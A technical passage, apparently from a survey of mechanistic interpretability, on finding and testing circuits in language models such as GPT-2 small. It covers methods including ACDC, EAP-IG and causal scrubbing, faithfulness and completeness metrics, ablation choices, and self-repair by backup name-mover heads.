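ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka compared. EAP-IG did nearly as well on some tasks with almost no compute, but badly on others. The policy took about 2,500 passes per behaviour after some 600,000 passes of training. It would have to handle roughly 100 behaviours before its total passes, including training, matched ACDC's, and its circuits would still be larger. For the unseen tasks, reaching the sizes in the table took about 40,000 further passes each. Khadka claims only that a pruning procedure can transfer to new tasks, not that it saves compute.

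The study is more useful as a check on attribution scores. Of the edges the policy kept, between 30% and 50% had scores too low to enter a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting these edges made the circuit worse on nine of ten behaviours. Khadka had to leave out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a candidate set of about 16,000 edges, half of those in the graph.

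*CircuitKIT*, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, makes it easier to run several of these methods on the same prompts. It offers 13 algorithms, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Seth and colleagues have tested six of them, including ACDC and contextual decomposition, on four model families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. Two of the six need no corrupted prompts, which helps when nobody can write matched pairs.

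Figures from different papers can't be combined to rank the methods. ACDC needed 211 edges to match the model well on IOI in Khadka's experiment, but Bhaskar and colleagues, who used different prompts and corruptions, found that it matched poorly with about 1,100. The 2025 benchmark *MIB* compares methods under the same conditions, and attribution methods and learned masks were best at locating circuits on it. As Seth and colleagues point out, the benchmark covers a fixed set of tasks, so its ranking may not hold for a researcher's own prompts.

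### Why a published circuit is a poor answer key

Many of these scores measure agreement with a circuit that people found by hand. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues had to turn a diagram of head classes into a list of edges. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. If an edge on this list is useless, a method that correctly rejects it still loses points.

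The reference circuit can be wrong, as the docstring circuit shows. ACDC left out two of its heads, 0.2 and 0.4, which turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts used, and included head 1.0, which the original researchers later added to improve their circuit's performance. Agreement with a reference is also weak evidence that a method's scores measure causal effects. EAP agreed with the published circuits better than ACDC did on average, but its scores matched exact patching poorly in the one case where Syed and colleagues compared them in detail.

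Models compiled from known programs are a reliable test of search methods because their correct circuits are known. ACDC recovered two of these circuits perfectly with zero ablation, but its AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.20 with corrupted prompts. Edge pruning also recovered both circuits with zero ablation. Compiled models are far tidier than trained ones, so success on them is only a minimum requirement.

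Another control is to run the search on a network with scrambled weights, which has no mechanism to find. Conmy and colleagues found that two older pruning methods could still improve their scores on such a network, particularly with zero ablation. Those methods are therefore more likely to identify circuits that don't exist.

The IOI circuit has been public since 2022, so a language model agent that does the research itself may list the right heads because its training data contained them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in scoring agents against published circuits. One possible test is to shuffle the heads within each layer, which leaves the model's output unchanged because the heads run in parallel and their outputs are added together. An agent that still names 9.9 and 9.6 after the shuffle has not found them by experiment.

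### Which method to use first

Exact patching of the heads in a small model takes so little compute that there is no reason to approximate it. For edges, EAP-IG is a sensible first step. A generous cutoff that keeps about 1,000 edges reduces the number of ACDC tests from 32,491 to about 1,000, and running ACDC with the edges in two different orders shows which ones can substitute for each other. Edge pruning is the better choice if the prompts vary widely and enough memory is available.

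Exact patching should then confirm every edge in the final account. It should also test some edges just below the cutoff and, whatever their scores, the connections into the queries and keys of any head that puts nearly all its attention on one token. Opposing heads need a separate search with a signed measure. Backup heads may stay inactive until other heads are removed, so even exact tests of one edge at a time can miss them.

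## Testing the whole proposed set

Whatever method researchers use to find the heads, they select most of them one at a time, so the set as a whole can still omit something the model uses or include unnecessary heads. To test the set, they ablate everything outside it at once and compare the ablated model with the full model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues base three tests on F(C), the mean logit difference over the IOI prompts after ablating every head outside the set C. M is the full model, K is any group of heads inside C, and C \ K is C without K.

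```
faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)|                    small
completeness:  |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|            small for every K
minimality:    |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|    large for some K, for each head v in C
```

The earlier toy model with two redundant circuits shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Suppose circuits C1 and C2 each find the right name, and the logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does.

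| Proposed circuit | F(M) | F(C) | F(C \ K) for K = C1 | F(M \ K) for K = C1 | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C1 and C2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both proposals are perfectly faithful. Removing C1 from the first proposal and from the model shows that the proposal is incomplete, because the model still has C2, which the proposal lacks.

The minimality test also removes a group K first, for a similar reason. If we remove one head v of C1 from the complete circuit, the logit difference doesn't change, and v looks useless. If we remove C2 first, removing v lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. Removing a head that plays no part in the behaviour would change nothing, whatever we removed beforehand. Without this third test, a researcher could propose the full model, which is always faithful and complete.

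### The scores of the IOI circuit

The 26 heads have a mean logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the full model's score, so the heads retain 87% of it.

Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and ran a greedy search for groups that would expose a gap. The random and class-wise groups gave only small gaps, but the greedy search found groups with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit fails the completeness test.

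The random subsets are weak evidence because each contains about half of the circuit, so it usually damages every stage of the mechanism. For example, only one random subset in 128 would remove all three name movers and spare all four S-inhibition heads.

The greedy search starts with an empty K, draws ten heads of the circuit at random, adds the one whose removal changes the circuit's score most, and repeats. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the groups with the largest gaps between the circuit's score and the model's. Because each step maximizes the change in the circuit's score rather than this gap, a more direct search might find even worse cases. One group contains two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11), an induction head (5.5) and a negative name mover (10.7). Such mixtures are hard to interpret, so the test shows that the circuit is incomplete without identifying what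 is missing.

To test minimality, Wang and colleagues found a group K for each head such that removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of F(M). The table gives some of the results.

| Head v | Removed beforehand (K) | F(C \ K) | After also removing v | Change as a share of F(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 9.9 | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
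| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 11.9 | all other name movers and the negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 9.6 passes because the formula takes the absolute value of the change. Removing the head here increased the logit difference by 0.20, even though it is supposed to raise the logit of the correct name. The table also lists the intact circuit at 2.62 instead of 3.10, which suggests that the two tests used different prompts or different averages for the ablation.

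A score of 1% is also easy to reach when the researcher can choose K freely. To interpret it, we would need to know how often heads outside the circuit reach 1% under the same treatment, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

They do compare the circuit with a smaller, "naive" one of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness score is 0.1, which means it matches the model more closely than the full 26-head circuit does. The absence of the negative name movers probably explains much of this. Removing both of them from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56, so a circuit without them can lose a good deal of logit difference by omitting other heads and still match the model.

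The naive circuit already fails the completeness test on random and class-wise groups of heads. It contains no backup name movers, so it cannot compensate as the model does when the name movers are missing. The full circuit's 13 extra heads therefore improve completeness on these simpler tests, but under the greedy search, the hardest test, both circuits have similarly large gaps.

### Six choices in one test

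A result such as "the circuit recovers 87%" depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define this kind of ablation test.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs; separate queries, keys and values; neurons; features | Heads |
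| Component | Nodes; edges; whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero; mean; value on another prompt; noise | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | Ignore them, or keep a head only at the positions the circuit names | Named positions |
| Direction | Destroy information in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

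They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

If the circuit is responsible for the behaviour, ablating it in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should leave it intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything else and restoring the circuit both measure how well the circuit reproduces the model, but ablating everything else is the stricter test. When a head is restored, every later component receives its clean output, so information can reach the answer through connections that aren't in the proposed circuit.

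Miller and colleagues changed the IOI test one choice at a time and measured the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovered.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use the value on another ABC prompt instead of the mean | Lower (statistically clear for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit names | Lower |
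| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first, as in "John and Mary … John" | Higher than on prompts that name the indirect object first |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. If Wang and colleagues had started with one of these combinations, they would have trusted their circuit much less and might have included other connections.

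Edge ablation with named positions matches the published claim most closely, since Wang and colleagues specified both edges and positions. It gave a median score well above 100%, which means that the parts the test removed were, on balance, reducing the model's preference for the right answer. Node ablation keeps every connection among the circuit's heads, while edge ablation cuts the unlisted ones. For example, head 10.7 suppresses names that earlier heads have already predicted. If the list of edges omits the connection from 9.9 to 10.7, the ablated model has less suppression than the real one and predicts "Mary" more strongly.

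Wang and colleagues computed their averages from a reference set of only about seven ABC prompts per template, which is probably too few to average out the names completely. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added prompts. A researcher can check whether a reference set is large enough by doubling it and seeing whether the score changes.

### How to average

Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.

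| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Share recovered | 75% | 200% | 137.5% |
| Absolute gap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Dividing the means gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the means. Miller and colleagues found that averaging percentages also gives substantially higher scores on IOI.

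The mean absolute gap between the circuit and the model is 0.75, three times the 0.25 gap between their means, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the means. Neither percentage measures how far the circuit is from the model on a typical prompt.

Percentages for single prompts can also become extremely large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%. Miller and colleagues saw outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, which are due more to small denominators than to the circuit. But results also varied widely among ordinary prompts, with the middle half covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. The IOI circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well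 as the mean.

Seth and colleagues instead use the same scale as for denoising, from 0 for the corrupted run to 1 for the clean run, and declare the score invalid if the two runs hardly differ or differ in the wrong direction. On this scale, the choice of corrupted prompt affects the percentage even if the circuit's error stays the same. With ABC prompts, an error of 0.46 gives 87%. With prompts that swap the names, the same error gives 94%, because the corrupted run scores about −3.56 instead of 0, which doubles the gap between the two runs.

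### A compiled model with two "true" circuits

Noisy measurement is a bigger problem if some behaviours have no single correct circuit for all these tests to approximate. Miller and colleagues argue that this is the case, using one of the two compiled models on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. The model receives a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

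One edge runs from the input directly to the model's only active attention head. The head uses only the encoding of each token's position from this edge. These encodings are the same on every prompt of a given length, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt of that length doesn't change the model's output, and the edge is not part of the circuit under this ablation. Setting the edge to zero removes the encodings and breaks the model, so the edge is part of the circuit under zero ablation. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the ablation used.

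This also explains why ACDC did much worse on the compiled models with corrupted prompts than with zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had defined the true circuits by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead defined them by replacing activations with those from another prompt, ACDC and two other search methods recovered both circuits perfectly, as long as all three searched over edges.

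A circuit for IOI has to include the parts that make the model produce a name at all if it is tested with zero ablation, but not if it is tested with mean ablation over ABC prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define an optimal circuit, so researchers also have to say which task they mean.

The scores of two other published circuits also depended on how they were tested. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the docstring circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with values from another prompt. Its scores were low when they kept each head only at its named positions, so the model apparently does relevant computation at other positions too.

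The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about one third, as expected from guessing. Ablating it with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced accuracy to 0%, because those values pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with such values. The original researchers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so this does not refute them, but it shows why a circuit's score should be reported alongside the result of ablating everything.

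### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which parts matter, but not whether each part does the job its label describes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part computes, then replaces every activation with one from another input on which, under that hypothesis, the part should compute the same thing. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

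The post illustrates this with a small network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the two with OR. Part C and the third number don't matter. To scrub the network on the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true":

1. Find a replacement for D. Any input on which the OR is also true will do, for example (8, 0, 4).
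2. On this new input, A should report "yes" and B should report "no". For A, draw an input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 2). For B, draw one whose second number is at most 3, such as (7, 1, 6).
3. Feed A the first number 4, and take the two numbers that supposedly don't matter to A from a random input. Do the same for B with the second number 1.
4. Run C on a random input.
5. Let D compute its output from these values of A, B and C, and compare the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

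The test repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. The network computes each answer from a mix of unrelated inputs that match only in the ways specified by the hypothesis.

For example, suppose each number is a random digit from 0 to 9, and the network works as described and is always right. Under the correct hypothesis, the scrubbed network is still always right. Suppose instead that the hypothesis omits B and treats only the first number as relevant. Testing it means running B on random inputs, and the network is then right 80.8% of the time. With randomly shuffled labels, the network would be right 73.1% of the time, so the incomplete hypothesis recovers (80.8 − 73.1) / (100 − 73.1), or 29%, of the performance.

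A false label can still pass the test. Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 4. The unscrubbed network is then wrong on the 4% of inputs where the first number is 4 and the second is at most 3. The scrubbed network is also wrong 4% of the time, though on different inputs. Scrubbing therefore leaves average performance unchanged, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though its threshold for A is wrong.

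Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether sequences of parentheses are balanced. The first claim was that three heads pass the important information to the output, two by counting parentheses and one by checking how deeply they nest. The second claim was about how the counting heads get their information, and the third was about how the nesting head gets its information. Testing the first and second claims together recovered 88% of the performance, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%.

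These percentages can make an explanation look better than it is. The scrubbed model that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, whereas always predicting the base rate of balanced sequences, regardless of input, would have given a loss of about 0.57. The score can still be high because 0% corresponds to the original model's loss on shuffled labels, which is about 4.4 for such a confident model.

The researchers also tested induction heads, in a two-layer model like the one in the path patching test described earlier. The simplest hypothesis again did poorly, recovering 35% of the loss according to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. A version that left four first-layer heads unscrubbed for the queries and keys recovered 91%. A more specific version, which assumed that three of these heads only attend to the current token when they affect the queries, recovered 86%. A vaguer hypothesis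 permits fewer replacements and so has fewer chances to fail, which means that scores are comparable only between hypotheses of similar detail and that the 86% is arguably the better result.

Redwood Research also describes cases that the method misses. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which of them a part responds to. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out opposing parts such as the negative name movers, since randomising parts that only lower performance on the tested prompts tends to improve the result. The method also treats every path through the model separately, so the computation it needs grows quickly with depth.

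Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later called the measure the most reasonable one available, but wrote that it had given mediocre results for IOI and had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Someone replying to his review pointed out that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well, which is compatible with his view because those models are toys in his sense.

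### Statistical tests and random circuits

The IOI tests have no threshold for deciding whether a gap of 0.46 is small, and no estimate of the gap that chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) supply both in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treat a circuit as a set of edges and apply three strict tests.

**Equivalence** means that, on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. The circuit fails if the data rule out a probability of outperforming the model between 0.4 and 0.6. The size of the differences doesn't matter. A circuit that scores 3.55 on every prompt where the model scores 3.56 would fail, while the circuit in the averaging example is perfectly balanced because it is too low on one prompt and too high on the other.

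**Independence.** After the experimenter ablates the circuit, the rest of the model should retain no information about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. This test is very demanding. For example, if the model slightly prefers "Mary" to "John" in any sentence, that preference may shift both scores together, even though it is unrelated to who received the drink.

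Shi and colleagues test **minimality** by checking whether removing an edge from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant edge, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and record the average absolute change in the score. For IOI they repeat this 10,000 times. They then look for circuit edges whose removal has no more effect than that, correcting for the number of edges they test. The original minimality test, which was applied to heads instead of edges, lacked this comparison.

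| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption in the paper reverses the meaning of its ticks, but the text makes clear which circuits passed.)

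Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not detect a failure. A small sample makes passing more likely, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure. Failures on large samples are more informative, but they don't show that a circuit is useless. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. As Shi and colleagues removed more IOI edges, faithfulness rose and fell instead of declining steadily, which they connect to the negative name mover heads.

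Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. Shi and colleagues build 100 random circuits, each by taking random walks from the input to the logits and adding the edges along them until the circuit reaches a chosen size. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if the probability that it is more faithful than a random circuit is significantly above 90%.

The IOI circuit passed even against random circuits with 90% of the whole model's edges, but this mainly shows that the model does the task badly when many edges are corrupted at random. Nearly every random circuit of that size lacks some of the IOI edges. If a random circuit kept each edge independently with a probability of 0.9, the chance that it contained all 1,041 edges on Conmy and colleagues' list would be about 1 in 10⁴⁸. The result does rule out the possibility that any large enough subgraph would suffice.

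The last test, partial necessity, measures whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. Presumably the parts left intact respond to the corrupted circuit by moving the answer further from the original than a fully corrupted run does. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

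A proposed circuit can easily outperform heads drawn at random from the whole model, since most heads contribute little to any one behaviour. Comparing it with the naive 13-head circuit is a harder and more useful test, because it shows what the other 13 heads add. Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes two baselines of the same size as the circuit: random subgraphs and the components with the largest weights. They also report how many standard deviations separate the circuit from the random average. As with Xu's groups of heads, this number means little if it is based on only a few random draws.

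### What a report of a circuit must state

Someone who wants to repeat or judge a test needs the following information:

- The prompts, templates and corrupted prompts, and whether the search for the circuit used the same ones.
- Whether the circuit consists of heads or edges, whether token positions count, and which parts outside it keep running. For IOI, these are the MLPs.
- All six ablation choices, including the size and grouping of the reference set. The test should match the claim, so a circuit described by edges and positions needs a test at that level.
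- The raw scores of the full model, the circuit and the model with everything ablated, along with the formula for any percentage. Other researchers can then convert the result to their own scale.
- The distribution over single prompts, including the worst ones, and separate results for each template and order of names.
- Scores under at least one other reasonable ablation. Seth and colleagues report several side by side for this reason.
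- How the researcher chose the groups K for completeness, how many there were, and the largest gap. "Complete on ten random subsets" is a much weaker claim than "complete under a greedy search".
- The group K and the signed change for each head in the minimality test, so that a case like 9.6 is visible.
- The score of random circuits of the same size, with the number of draws and the sampling method, and the score of the simplest circuit that does nearly as well.
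- How much the circuit changes when the search runs on a different sample of prompts. Seth and colleagues divide the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 26 heads with 20 in common would score 20/32, or 0.63.

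## When heads compensate for or depend on one another

All the tests so far remove heads or replace their output, and the rest of the model can respond to the change. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they knocked out all three name movers together to check that they had missed no copies. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The name movers are the heads that write the answer, but this knockout alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

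### What replaces the name movers

After knocking out the name movers, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affect the logits. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads resemble name movers, two (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 mainly copies the first mention of the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second mention.

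*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, repeated the knockout with zero ablation and one sentence template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone does little harm, but ablating both does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects. Even then, about half of the original logit difference remains, so heads other than these eleven can also favour the right name.

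Direct logit attribution shows how the contributions shift when the name movers are gone.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | Direct contribution, name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backup heads supply only about half of the replacement. Much of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers, since a copy-suppressing head such as 10.7 has less to suppress without the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect of 10.7 on the logit difference changed from −1.25 to +0.27 when they ablated the name movers.

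*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether the backup heads' response matters by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response is also gradual, with the backups' outputs growing by an average of 3%, then 8%, then 15% as the name movers were removed one by one.

The label "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised each head twice, once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated. A positive number in the table means the head helps the right answer.

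| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second mention of the subject | 0.34 | 0.36 |
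| 11.2 | Copies the first mention of the subject | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect before and after the knockout. The largest change is in head 11.2, which opposes the right answer in the intact model and supports it after the knockout. This doesn't contradict the original experiment, because Wang and colleagues selected heads for a large direct effect after the knockout, and a head's effect can be large then without having increased.

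### Self-repair in other models and on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in their Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. For each factual prompt, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. After each replacement, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

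In the examples shown, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLPs normally lower this logit, but after the ablation they lowered it less, which also helped it recover.

Whole layers are large units, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on the kind of text the models were built to predict, including a million tokens of the Pile for the Pythia models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

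```
self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else responds, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a helpful head means that changes in later components lowered the logit further, which Rushing and Nanda treat as damage rather than repair.

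On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied too much to fit a simple rule such as "late heads recover 70%". For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the damage from ablating the head. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore suggest steady compensation when the model compensates fully on some prompts and not at all on others.

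### Rescaling by the final layer norm

Some of this repair needs no later head or MLP. Removing a head can shorten the residual stream, and the final layer norm then divides everything else by a smaller factor. With S for the factor before the ablation and S′ for the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)
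```

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.30 of the 0.51 loss, which is more than half.

Ablating a head that supports the right token usually shortens the residual stream, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as other components. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The layer norm's scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Only the final layer norm could have caused this increase, because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel and no other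 component comes after these heads.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Its share should be smaller when the measure is a logit difference, because multiplying both names' logits by 1.02 raises a difference of 3.56 by only 0.07 but raises a single logit of 15 by 0.30. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the scaling factors throughout GPT-2 small at their original values, the IOI backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in effect.

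Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally erase what a head writes. When the head is missing, these neurons erase less. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt, so a researcher could not add a fixed set of them to the circuit.

### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that the model learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied still compensated, even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It may still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2, but testing that would require training two models that differ only in whether they used dropout.

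Copy suppression explains some of the compensation as a by-product, because it weakens whenever the model's prediction weakens, whatever the cause. On this view, the model didn't need to learn a response to missing heads, which it never encountered in training. Rescaling is also a by-product, because it would happen in any network that normalises its residual stream.

Neither mechanism explains why another attention layer should contribute more. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that successive layers refine the same prediction. A later layer would then contribute more when earlier layers leave more error to correct. They regard this as speculative and their evidence for it as preliminary.

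Heads may also look redundant only because the prompts are so uniform. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfect copies of a head, but two heads that do different things on ordinary text could easily do the same thing on one kind of sentence. Measuring the heads on varied text would help to distinguish this overlap from a real backup.

### Interaction effects

Compensation is one case of a more general problem, which is that a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising differ by exactly this dependence. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the head's output and Y the logit difference. There are four possible runs:

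- **Y(a)** is the ordinary clean run.
- **Y(a, M(a′))** is the clean run with the head's corrupted output, as in noising.
- **Y(a′, M(a))** is the corrupted run with the head's clean output, as in denoising.
- **Y(a′)** is the ordinary corrupted run.

```
denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
noising effect   = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
INT              = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

noising effect = denoising effect + INT
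```

INT, the interaction, is how much more the head matters when everything else is in its clean state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" because the rest of the model supplies only corrupted information. The name follows a convention in causal statistics, and other researchers define the terms the opposite way, so "pure" doesn't mean that denoising is the better measurement.

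The interaction arises because a head adds its output to a running sum, and later layers respond non-linearly to the total. When the prompt changes, the head's output changes, and so do the contributions from other routes, such as the other heads in the layer and the residual stream. Suppose a head contributes 1 on the clean prompt, the other routes contribute 2, and both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt.

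| Run | Head | Other routes | Output if later layers return the sum | Output if later layers square the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect | | | 1 | 5 |
| Denoising effect | | | 1 | 1 |
| INT | | | 0 | 4 |

With the square, 4 of the 5 units in the noising effect belong to neither the head nor the other routes alone. A researcher cannot remove this part by patching more carefully, because every head has such a route around it. The interaction can still be small, as the general formula shows:

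```
INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B
```

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the prompts, δ_B is the change in what arrives by the other routes, and H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. In the example, their product is 1 · 2 · 2 = 4. If the two prompts are nearly the same, or the later computation is nearly linear, the interaction is close to zero.

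Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the noising and denoising rankings of heads in GPT-2 small on IOI and other tasks. How close the prompts were to each other explained much of the variation in how well the two rankings agreed.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
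| IOI, ABC names | 0.509 |

The gender-bias result fits this explanation less well, since those prompts also differ by only one word. The correlation fell further in larger models, to as low as 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

The two methods can agree closely and still miss part of the circuit. Noising with swapped names ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, but noising with ABC names ranks one of them, head 5.5, second in the whole model.

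Most compiled models are a poor test of how well a method handles interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs compiled into transformers and found that in 99 of them the interaction was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A search method can therefore recover these circuits perfectly and still miss backup heads in a trained model.

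### Heads that noising or denoising misses

The table shows some of the IOI heads with ABC prompts, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Ranks are out of 144, with the most helpful head first.

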